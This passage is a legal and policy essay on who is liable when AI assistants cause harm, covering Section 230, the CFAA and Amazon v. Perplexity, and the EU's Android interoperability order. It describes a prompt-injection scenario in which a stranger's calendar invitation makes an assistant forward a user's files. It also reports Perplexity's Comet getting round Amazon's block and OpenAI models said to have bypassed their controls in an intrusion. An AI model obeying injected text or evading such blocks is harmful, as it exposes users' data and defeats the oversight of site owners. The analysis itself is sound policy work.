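A platform can still be liable for its own promises. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit let Cecilia Barnes sue Yahoo over an employee's promise to take down fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted, though she could not sue Yahoo for hosting them. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024) the same court let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against fraudulent adverts, but barred their negligence claim about the same adverts. If Google told users that it had vetted every assistant for security, Ana could have a stronger claim based on that statement than on the quality of the vetting.

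It is less certain whether platforms are immune from claims about their design. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash that killed three young men, one of whom had been using a Snapchat feature that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed their parents' claim to proceed because Snap had designed the feature itself and could have made it safer without changing anything its users wrote. Later panels have rejected claims that plaintiffs presented as being about design but that were really about other users' messages.

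The closest case to one involving an agent may be *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The city barred rental websites from processing bookings for homes that were not on its register. The websites argued that this made them police their listings, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because they could still display any listing they liked. They only had to check each booking against the register before completing it, and the court treated processing a transaction as separate from publishing.

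These rulings suggest different answers for different parts of Ana's case. In variant B, a stranger wrote the malicious invitation, and Google stored and displayed it. A claim that Google should have filtered the text would treat Google as the publisher of someone else's words, so Section 230 would probably defeat it. A claim that Google issued a token broader than the assistant needed looks more like *HomeAway*, because Google granted that permission itself and could have narrowed it without judging the text. Google could reply that the token only released messages written by other people, but that seems weak because Ana's friends object to who received their messages, not to what the messages contained.

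The vendor would have an even harder time claiming immunity under Section 230. The statute protects against liability for publishing other people's content, and nobody has published anything when the vendor's assistant sends €800 to the wrong Marta. A vendor that compiles profiles and sells them isn't protected either, because it created the profiles.

A model developer would struggle to meet Section 230's requirement that the information come from another party. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and a language model generates new text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though these remarks do not bind courts. Courts have long protected search engines that excerpt and rank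 other people's text, and a developer could fairly argue that the same protection applies when a model quotes a web page. That argument is weak when the output is a command to forward files, even if the model copied the address from a stranger's invitation, because the address did no harm until software acted on it.

A separate provision of Section 230 protects services that block material they consider objectionable, and a platform might invoke it to defend shutting out a rival's assistant. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), Malwarebytes had labelled the programs of Enigma, another security company, as a threat. The Ninth Circuit held that the provision does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. A platform that loses this immunity can be sued, but the plaintiff must still show that it broke some other law, as Enigma had to.

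### The anti-hacking law before AI agents

Congress wrote the CFAA in the 1980s to punish people who break into computers. A company can also sue under it, but must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) gave platforms strong power to shut out third parties that their users had let in. Power ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it used the accounts of consenting users to send invitations to their friends on Facebook. Facebook sent a letter ordering Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission had been enough at first, but not after Facebook's letter. It compared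 Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and enters the bank carrying a shotgun, whom the bank can eject despite the friend's permission.

Two later cases narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer, regardless of the reason for entering. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that copying profiles which LinkedIn displays to everyone is probably not access "without authorisation", because no login is needed to see them. LinkedIn still won the case, after a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

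In variant A, Ana allowed the vendor to read her mail and Google issued a token for it, so the vendor was entitled to every message it read. The vendor planned to sell profiles, but under *Van Buren* an improper purpose does not turn authorized access into a CFAA violation.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. When the user asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The judges took the clearest technical account from *Brief of Amici Curiae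 Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to the brief, only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. The two sides fought mainly over the "user-agent string", a short label that a browser sends with each request. A label revealing that an agent was active would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reported on the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier anyway on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label to escape detection.

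Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop on 31 October 2025 and sued a few days later. No statute obliged Amazon to give Comet access. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had described the matter as a close call, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, which is essentially the *Power Ventures* rule. She also accepted that the many hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet had cost well over $5,000. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported eight days after the order that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold before it could take full effect.

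### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Smith wrote that the Assistant is neither, however advanced it may be. The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. Following *Van Buren*, it took access to mean getting inside a system. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but on this evidence it did not enter Amazon's servers. The customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The claim under California's similar statute failed for the same reason.

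Perplexity had compared Comet with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout. Amazon answered that Safari does not decide where to click. The court found neither side's precedents a good match. In *Power Ventures* the judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether that access was authorised. Perplexity relied on a 2022 case about a browser extension called UpVoice, but the Assistant does more than that program, which only recorded what users saw.

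The court was also wary because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts must read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, prosecutors could charge Perplexity's customers with helping.

The reasoning is tidy, but it gives great weight to where the software runs. Perplexity's servers work out how the Assistant should navigate the store, so the company has considerable control even though, on the court's description, it does not contact Amazon directly. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, they would contact Amazon directly and that description would no longer fit. A vendor's servers would likewise contact Google directly if they fetched Ana's mail with a token. That arrangement is closer to *Power Ventures*, so a vendor that found a way to continue after Google had cancelled the token and told it to stop could still face a CFAA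 claim. An assistant that taps through the mail app on her phone would be safer under the August ruling. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to prefer screen automation, the method platform operators are least able to control.

The court left open whether the result would differ if other evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough for Perplexity itself to have entered Amazon's servers. It expressly declined to rule on tort claims or create a legal regime for agents. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims.

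Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) concludes that the ruling may give AI developers some protection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes it as a better precedent than the one it replaced, but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as he reads them, RMG gave its customers the software and then kept helping them, for instance by disguising where their requests came from. Goldman thinks the two results may be compatible if a software provider becomes responsible once it helps its customers enough. Nobody yet knows how much help is enough, and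 he expects inconsistent judgments and high legal bills while courts work it out.

### Whether a site owner should be able to say no

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to respect a site's decision to refuse them. In its public statement, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) raises a more serious concern about security. It says Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. If that is right, Amazon's customers would have little recourse against Perplexity after a breach, and many would presumably complain to Amazon.

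According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people adverts. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including "Buy For Me", so it has the same mixed motives as Google when it assesses a rival's assistant.

The court found Amazon's evidence of danger weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the court doubted that Amazon would lose customers this way, because they had chosen to use the Assistant. These findings don't prove that shopping agents are safe, since Amazon had to show a likely and irreparable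 injury to itself, and harm to customers counted only to the extent that it harmed Amazon.

EFF sees the case as part of a familiar pattern in which large companies use the CFAA to intimidate people who build helpful tools. It advises programmers on their legal risks and says the statute comes up often, even for people who only make software that others use to visit websites in new ways. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Facebook's treatment of the New York University researchers, who also used a browser tool, gives that warning some support.

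These groups are right that a criminal statute is a crude way to settle which software a shopper may use. But a customer's consent is little evidence that an agent is safe, and a site that must serve an agent that doesn't identify itself cannot treat it more cautiously than a human visitor. Disclosure would address much of Amazon's security concern, but it would also let Amazon block every rival, which is why Perplexity resisted it. American law has no rule that both requires agents to identify themselves and protects them from being blocked for doing so.

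### What Amazon did next

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to MLex, it argued that the panel had ignored both the district judge's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. It also warned of rogue agents and called website owners "best positioned" to guard against them. This is a least-cost-avoider argument, and it could be used against Amazon, because a victim could ask why a company that says it can prevent the harm most easily did not do so. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court denied Amazon's request on 10 September.

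Ten days later Amazon began to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta, citing security, privacy and transparency. It had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), and Meta had declined (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage.

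Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". The August ruling allows this, since the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon lost one legal means of keeping agents out, but it still has its technical barriers and its contracts.

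On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the accusation concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon and Amazon can prove it, the August ruling could lose much of its force, because the judges limited it to the evidence they had.

### If the customer accesses, does the customer pay?

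Amazon's notice is addressed to customers, and the ruling also draws attention to them. Goldman asks whether Perplexity's users could be liable if Perplexity is not. A CFAA claim against them looks weak because customers are normally entitled to log into their own accounts, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make them criminals. A contract claim is more plausible. Amazon is unlikely to sue a shopper over one order, but it could close her account. Goldman worries that people may run into real legal trouble if they have to check every site's rules before sending an agent there.

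Being the person who accesses a site does not automatically make someone liable for everything the agent does on it, because the court interpreted only one word in an anti-hacking law. Ana would owe her friends compensation only if another rule made her responsible, for example if she had chosen the assistant carelessly or ignored warnings about it.

In variant A, Ana's friends have their strongest claim against the vendor, under state privacy and consumer protection law. The ruling does not affect such claims. Disclaimers in the vendor's terms might bind Ana, who accepted them, but should not bind friends who never saw them. A claim against Google would be much less likely to succeed than in Canada, unless Google had broken a promise about the assistant.

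The court's view of an agent as only a tool fits Variant B badly, because it is unclear whose tool the assistant was. Ana had asked it to read her calendar, but the stranger made it forward the files. The CFAA fits the stranger's conduct well, since he deliberately used the assistant to get at files he had no right to see, but nobody can find him. The vendor probably did not violate the CFAA, because it did not intend the theft. Ana would have to argue that the vendor was negligent to sell an assistant that follows instructions in calendar invitations. The vendor might cite the August ruling and reply that the user acts and the company only supplies software. The court refused to decide that point for tort claims, and its reasons for reading a criminal statute narrowly have no bearing on who should pay for the harm caused by a badly secured product.

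Calling the assistant a tool could hurt Ana most in variant C. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose official commentary starts from the principle that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. Federal law entitles a customer to a refund for an unauthorised electronic payment only if someone else started it without authority. Ana's bank could use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to argue that she made the payment herself, using software. If she answers that the vendor made it, the bank can invoke the exception for people the customer has given access to her account. Either way, the bank can refuse the refund, and Ana has to recover the €800 from the vendor or the wrong Marta.

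## The EU order that opens Android to rival assistants, 2022 to 2026

Amazon may still block an AI agent from its American store, but Google will soon have much less freedom to do the same on Android phones in Europe. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, and Google has had to comply with it since March 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission issued an order specifying what the act requires Google to do for rival AI assistants. In its explanation of the order, the Commission details what Google must open and when, but doesn't mention who compensates people if an assistant abuses the access. That therefore depends on other EU law and on how much control Google keeps.

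### Three articles of the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products use the features of its operating system as effectively as its own products do, free of charge. Engineers call this interoperability. The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures", which it must justify, to keep the access from compromising the integrity of its system. Integrity means, roughly, that the system keeps working as its maker designed it. The exception does not mention users' privacy or security, although Article 6(4), on outside apps and app stores, lets a gatekeeper help users protect their security.

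Article 6(9) lets a user, or a company she authorises, demand continuous, real-time access to the data she has provided or generated in one of the gatekeeper's designated services. This is a weak basis for access to Ana's mailbox, because the Commission designated Android, Search, Maps, YouTube and other Google services in 2023, but not Gmail. Her assistant has a stronger claim under Article 6(7), since the Android order covers access to Gmail and Calendar through the phone's operating system. If the assistant instead fetched the same mail from Google's servers with a token, it would be using access that the DMA does not clearly require. Google would then be closer to Facebook's position with the quiz app, and would find it harder to argue that it had to give the access.

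Under Article 8(1), whatever a gatekeeper does to comply with the DMA must also comply with other law, including the GDPR and the rules on cybersecurity and product safety. Google therefore cannot excuse a badly secured interface by saying that the DMA required it. It also cannot use privacy law as a pretext for closing the interface. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DMA, while the maximum under the GDPR is 4%, so Google might conclude that admitting a doubtful assistant risks a smaller fine than refusing it.

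### Apple may not decide whom to trust

In March 2025, the Commission specified for the first time what Article 6(7) requires, in a decision on Apple. The decision covered nine features that connect iPhones to other devices, such as watches from other manufacturers (Bologa, 2026, *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*).

Wolters Kluwer quotes the Commission's reasoning that the EU's legislators had considered accepting cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting interoperability, but settled on integrity alone. The Commission said Apple could not exclude a company merely because it was a third party. It called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else could verify, and refused to let Apple decide case by case who deserved access.

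A gatekeeper can hardly be at fault for misjudging a company's trustworthiness if it isn't allowed to assess it. Apple did, however, keep some influence over what companies do once they have access. Notifications can contain private messages, bank transactions and medical reminders, and Bologa reports that Apple now forwards them to other companies' accessories if the user permits it. Apple's developer terms ban using this information for advertising, profiling or training AI models, and restrict storing it on remote servers.

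Similar terms on Android would prohibit what the vendor does in variant A. Facebook's contract prohibited Kogan from selling data too, so the terms would help Ana's contacts only if somebody enforced them.

### What a gatekeeper may ask a newcomer

In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact. The draft has chapters on third-party apps, portability and several other duties, but none on Article 6(7), so it applies to the Android order mostly by analogy.

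Paragraph 92 states that the provider of an operating system and the developer of an app are generally separate controllers. An assistant is an app, so the analogy is close. There are exceptions. For example, a footnote says that an app that relies on the gatekeeper's advertising identifier may share control with the gatekeeper.

Under paragraph 93, the app developer is responsible and liable for its own processing, so the gatekeeper should let the developer choose how to comply with the GDPR. The gatekeeper also should not limit the types of processing the developer carries out (paragraph 101). Apple's ban on profiling and model training is hard to reconcile with that, though Apple could reply that its terms concern a different article of the DMA.

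The portability chapter goes further. Under paragraph 106, a gatekeeper that hands over data is not responsible for what the recipient does with them. European regulators adopted the same rule for the GDPR's portability right in 2017, but the DMA's right is continuous. The chapter has no specific rule for a case in which Google learns that a recipient is selling the data and keeps sending more. It contains only a general duty to protect continuous access against unauthorised processing.

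Before sending data, a gatekeeper may ask who the recipient is and whether the data will leave Europe. Under paragraph 131, the gatekeeper should not ask what the recipient wants the data for, how it complies with the GDPR, or whether it has faced proceedings under that law or suffered data breaches. The draft's reason is that past conduct does not necessarily predict future compliance.

That reason is weak. A record of breaches is an imperfect predictor, but insurers and banks routinely use imperfect predictors. A better argument is that a gatekeeper could delay its rivals indefinitely with questionnaires, and that regulators are better placed than a competitor to judge GDPR compliance.

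After Cambridge Analytica, the FTC made Facebook vet developers in nearly the opposite way to the European draft. Meta, which is also a gatekeeper, can probably obey both authorities, because the FTC's vetting duties exclude transfers that users start under a portability standard. In 2014, Facebook refused Kogan's request for extra data on the ground that his quiz did not need them. That refusal would still be improper under the European draft if a user had authorised him to receive the data under Article 6(9).

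The gatekeeper still has duties for its own part of the transfer. It must prevent disclosure to unauthorised parties (paragraph 129), check that the request really comes from the user or someone she authorised (132), keep proof of the authorisation (134) and encrypt the data in transit (135). For apps, it should also offer access in small enough portions that a developer can take only what it needs (99). Google would be at fault under these rules if it gave Ana's mail to an assistant she had never authorised. In variant A she authorised the vendor, so these rules don't help her contacts.

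Paragraphs 112 to 116 give the contacts some protection. A gatekeeper must hand over their data along with the user's, but it should offer a tool for excluding other people's data and warn recipients that they are responsible for the data they take. It should also give people it has already identified a link to a list of the companies that received their data. A friend of Ana's who has a Google account could then learn the vendor's name, which she would need to complain or sue. But the link may be in a privacy notice, where few people would find it.

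The guidelines are not final, so the ban on asking about past breaches could still be removed. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions* (2026) said in March that the final version would follow in the last quarter of the year. Bologa still described the guidelines as a draft on 28 October, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines that the EDPB adopted in September concern a different law, the DSA.

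### What Google must open, and when

The European Commission opened proceedings on Android in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July. According to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is legally binding, but such proceedings do not themselves lead to fines, because they specify what a gatekeeper must do without judging its conduct so far.

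About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and Gemini already has deep access to those devices. The order requires Google to give competitors equally effective access to 11 features, on both its own phones and other manufacturers' Android phones. The European Commission lists the features as follows:

| Feature | What it gives an assistant | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
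| Long press of the home button | The user can open the assistant on top of any screen | No |
| Always-on hotword | The assistant starts when the user says its wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to app data | One place to search data stored on the phone, if the apps and the user share them | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents and location, for suggestions the user has not asked for | Yes |
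| Ambient data | Live input and output from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Set tasks inside apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Control of an app in a separate window, by imitating the user | Yes |
| System integration | Control of settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use of AI models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano | No |
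| On-device model implementation | The ability to run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | The ability to work while the user is doing something else | No |

Commentators count the features differently. A post on Wolters Kluwer's site lists 12, apparently because it counts access to Google's own apps separately. An earlier post on the same site, *All for One and One for None*, counted nine in the April draft.

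Five of the eleven features may require a certificate, and the choice of which five is a little surprising. An assistant may need a certificate to switch off Bluetooth but not to receive a live stream from the microphone and camera. The user must consent to that stream under the same conditions that apply to Google, but other people in the room don't have to consent, so certification might have mattered more for the stream than for the Bluetooth setting.

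The models on the phone also matter for liability. If Ana's assistant runs on Gemini Nano, Google is both the platform operator and the model developer, and the order requires it to supply the model. Ana could then argue that Google's model misread the malicious invitation in variant B. Google would reply that it had no say in what the vendor used the model for.

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. It has four weeks to assess each application. The features must be available in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let phones listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

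### What Google has appealed

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had challenged both of the Commission's July decisions, the one on Android and another that makes it share search data with competing search engines. The cases are at the General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, as reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

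An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension. Google has asked for one, but in a statement reported in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), its spokesperson linked the request only to Article 6(11), the rule on search data. The dates for Android therefore still apply.

This does not show that Google thinks the Android order is less dangerous than it says. Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, but the Android changes are not due until the summer, so a court might not consider them urgent. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request yet.

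### How much of the danger comes from rivals?

Google and Apple raised security objections before the final decision. Google objected that the April draft would force it to give access to sensitive hardware, according to Beebom's *EU Could Soon Force Google to Share Its Most Powerful Android AI*. Apple (2026) argued in its consultation response that voice activation could record people accidentally or without authorization, that the rules on data access and actions in apps created further risks, and that the draft conflicted with EU cybersecurity law. Apple has its own interest in the Android rules because Article 6(7) also applies to iPhones. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objected on economic grounds and warned of "de facto public utility regulation" that would discourage innovation.

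Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, argued for the order, saying that competitors need access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own and that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Commission responds to security concerns by saying that the GDPR and cybersecurity law continue to apply, that users choose which assistants to admit, and that Google may set conditions for the most sensitive features.

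Ana's case shows that "security" covers several different problems, though both sides tend to discuss it as one. In variant B, a stranger takes over an assistant through an invitation. Gemini also reads messages from strangers, and owning the operating system does not make a company immune to prompt injection. If screen automation is too dangerous for a well-built rival, Google should explain why it is safe for Gemini. It may have an explanation, such as better testing or closer control over the software, but a rival could also show that it has those qualities.

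In Variant A, by contrast, the harm comes from a dishonest vendor, and opening the phone to many companies makes it more likely that one of them is dishonest. Google has a better argument here, but it is about privacy and trust, which the Commission had ruled out as grounds for refusing access when it dealt with Apple.

### The certificate gives Google some control back

The April draft would have opened the features by early 2027. The July decision moved the date to August and added the option of certification for five features. The objections presumably had some effect.

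Wolters Kluwer criticises the result. The five restricted features let an assistant see what is happening on the phone and act on it, the abilities a competitor most needs to match Gemini. According to its analysis, Google may check whether an assistant has "advanced reasoning capabilities", whether its maker has protected it against the main risks of agents, and whether the maker keeps up with new vulnerabilities. Independent bodies may also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears appeals. The Commission will find such broad criteria hard to supervise because it cannot test them as it could a technical interface.

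Competitors will also find it harder to monitor Google themselves. The draft would have required Google to supply a version of every implementation report for publication. The decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

This is inconsistent with the Apple decision, as the analysis finds. Its more likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than watches and other connected devices. That seems a good reason for some kind of check, because a hijacked assistant can read Ana's files and send them elsewhere, while a misbehaving watch can leak a notification. The added risk is a less convincing reason for letting Google choose who checks its competitors and who hears the complaints. Under EU payment law, national regulators do that job.

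Payment law also requires newcomers to carry insurance, but Google probably cannot require it of vendors. The conditions for certification must concern privacy, security and integrity, and the Commission does not allow "further commercial requirements", which might well include a demand for €1 million of liability cover. A vendor with excellent security could therefore be certified and still lack the money to compensate people it harms.

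### Would Google be allowed to suspend Ana's assistant?

According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features when it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause users severe and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer criticises the order for not defining how strong the evidence must be, and notes that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have flagged harmless ones.

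The test also fits Ana's three variants poorly. In variant A, the vendor's practice is deliberate, but the people it harms are mostly Ana's contacts, who may not be "users", and a sale of profiles may hurt them months later. In variant B, the harm is severe and immediate, but the stranger caused it, so Google would have to argue that leaving a known weakness unfixed is a practice of the assistant. In variant C, one payment to the wrong Marta clearly would not meet the test, though thousands of such payments might.

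Google could also revoke the certificate if the assistant no longer met the conditions, rely directly on the integrity exception in Article 6(7), or block the app as malicious software if the vendor was really a thief. But each option has its own test. A suspension covers only the five restricted features, so a suspended assistant could still receive the live microphone stream if the user had allowed it.

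### Does the power to check create a duty to check?

According to the available accounts of the order, Google may set conditions on access and may suspend it, but is not required to do either. The DMA does not give Ana or her contacts a claim against a gatekeeper for giving access too freely. They would have to base a claim on the GDPR or national negligence law.

The GDPR argument starts from Google's duty to secure the data it controls with measures that suit the risk, a duty that Article 8(1) of the DMA keeps in force. If Google has convincing evidence that an assistant is leaking files and the legal power to cut it off, doing so looks like an appropriate measure. Google could reply that its duty covers only its own processing, and that the draft guidelines make the vendor alone responsible for what happens after the transfer. That is a good answer for files already on the vendor's servers,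 but a much weaker one for files that Google's software releases after Google has that evidence.

Suppose ten users report on 3 September 2027 that the same calendar invitation made Ana's assistant send out their files. Google confirms the reports on 5 September but does not suspend the assistant until 20 September, and 5,000 more users lose files in between. The first ten have little to hold against Google, but the later 5,000 have a serious argument because Google already knew about the problem and could have stopped it.

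A duty to suspend quickly would also give Google a legal reason to switch off a competitor, so courts would have to apply the duty only when Google has at least the evidence that the order requires for a suspension. Otherwise Google could owe damages for failing to make a suspension that the DMA forbade.

Certifying badly is a separate kind of fault, which the CJEU considered in 2017 in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. A French company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and a German firm had certified the company's quality system. The Court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the implants, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. It left to national law whether patients could claim damages from the certifier.

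A court could apply the same approach to assistants. A certifier that ran sensible tests would not be liable just because a new attack later succeeded, but one that ignored warnings might be. The comparison is imperfect because EU law required certification for the implants, whereas Google can choose whether to have a certification programme.

That choice may count against Google. It may impose conditions only if they are strictly necessary, so to keep its programme it must argue that uncertified assistants would endanger the system. After a hijacking, the victims could cite those arguments against it. If Google had told the Commission that a test against malicious invitations was indispensable, it would struggle to convince a court that it did not matter whether anyone had carried out the test properly.

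Even a careful certifier would catch only some abuses. In four weeks, it could send an assistant a hundred malicious invitations, count how often the assistant obeys, and check whether it asks before paying someone with a common first name. But no test on a phone can reveal that a vendor plans to sell profiles from its own servers next year. Certification could therefore support a claim against Google in variants B and C, but hardly in variant A.

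If an independent body runs the tests and issues the certificate, it becomes the fifth company in the dispute. Ana's claim would then be against that body, unless Google had approved an incompetent one or ignored later warnings.

### Assistants without a certificate

The Commission states that users will "always be able to explicitly consent" to the assistants they install accessing any of the features. Ana's consent is probably needed in addition to the certificate, since Google's conditions would restrict nobody if consent alone were enough. The Commission's explanation does not describe an opt-out from certification. Read literally, however, the statement could let her open even the restricted features to an assistant that had failed certification. The terms that Google must publish in 2027 may settle which reading is correct.

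If they let users override a failed certification, Google will have a strong defence against claims by anyone who clicks past a clear warning. That defence would not work against claims by Ana's contacts, who never saw the warning.

An uncertified assistant can still use the six open features and ask for a token to Ana's Google account. If the user agrees, it can also read the screen and press buttons through Android's accessibility service, which was designed for people with disabilities. Google cannot set eligibility conditions for the six open features, so a victim could not reasonably blame it for letting the assistant use them. She would have to find some other fault, such as a Google consent screen that did not make clear that the microphone would stay on.

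A vendor that expects to fail certification has a reason to use the accessibility service or a token instead, and its customers would then use an untested assistant.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of products that contain software, partly addresses Apple's complaint about conflicts with cybersecurity law. It makes each manufacturer responsible for its own product. The vendor must design its assistant securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide updates, whether or not Google has certified it. Google has the same duties for the software it puts on the market. The Commission expects the act to apply alongside the Android order.

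The act also requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The calendar invitation in variant B probably qualifies, since the stranger used a weakness in the assistant to steal files. The vendor must also inform affected users, but it does not have to tell Google. Google, which can suspend the assistant for everyone, might therefore learn of the attack late unless its certification terms require vendors to tell it as well. Google could easily justify such a term as a security condition, but the term would also make it much harder for Google to claim later that it had not known about the attack.

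Under the act's original timetable, the reporting duty applies from September 2026 and the main security requirements from 11 December 2027. Google must open Android by 1 August 2027, so rival assistants may have the new access for about four months before the main security requirements apply. Most of the act's requirements will not apply to assistants already on the market in December until their makers substantially modify them. In the meantime, the vendor still has security duties under the GDPR, and for the five restricted features Google's certificate may be the only check before an assistant reaches Ana's phone.

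## What tests and incidents show about who could have prevented the harm

Most of the legal arguments about Ana's assistant depend on who could have prevented the harm, and when. Incidents and experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, give part of the answer. None of them involves the Android order, because Google does not have to open the features until August 2027.

Bologa mentions a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators traced it to OpenAI models that had bypassed their controls. Nobody had given those models permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so this was a break-in and is little evidence of how software misuses permission it has.

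### Extensions that sold what they read

Like an assistant, a browser extension has its user's permission to read nearly everything on the screen. Avast, a Czech antivirus company, offered extensions that it promised would protect people from tracking. The extensions also collected browsing histories, which Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold to more than 100 other companies. In 2024 Avast settled with the FTC for $16.5 million, intended to compensate consumers, and accepted a ban on selling such data for advertising.

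The browser makers could have acted sooner because they ran the stores that distributed the extensions. Mozilla and Opera removed them in December 2019, after the software developer Wladimir Palant showed how much data they collected. The scale of the data sales became public only the next month, when journalists obtained internal documents. An outsider could detect the collection by watching what left his own computer, but he could not see the sales. Ana's contacts could not detect abuse even by watching what the assistant sent out, because an honest assistant also sends her mail to a model.

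Vetting by the platform may not help much either. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN, an extension with about six million users, was copying users' conversations with AI chatbots and sharing them with a data broker. The extension carried Google's "Featured" badge, which is supposed to indicate quality. According to Koi, an update that July had added the copying. A certificate for an assistant would have the same weakness if the vendor could change the product after the test.

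### The stolen keys of the Drift chat agent

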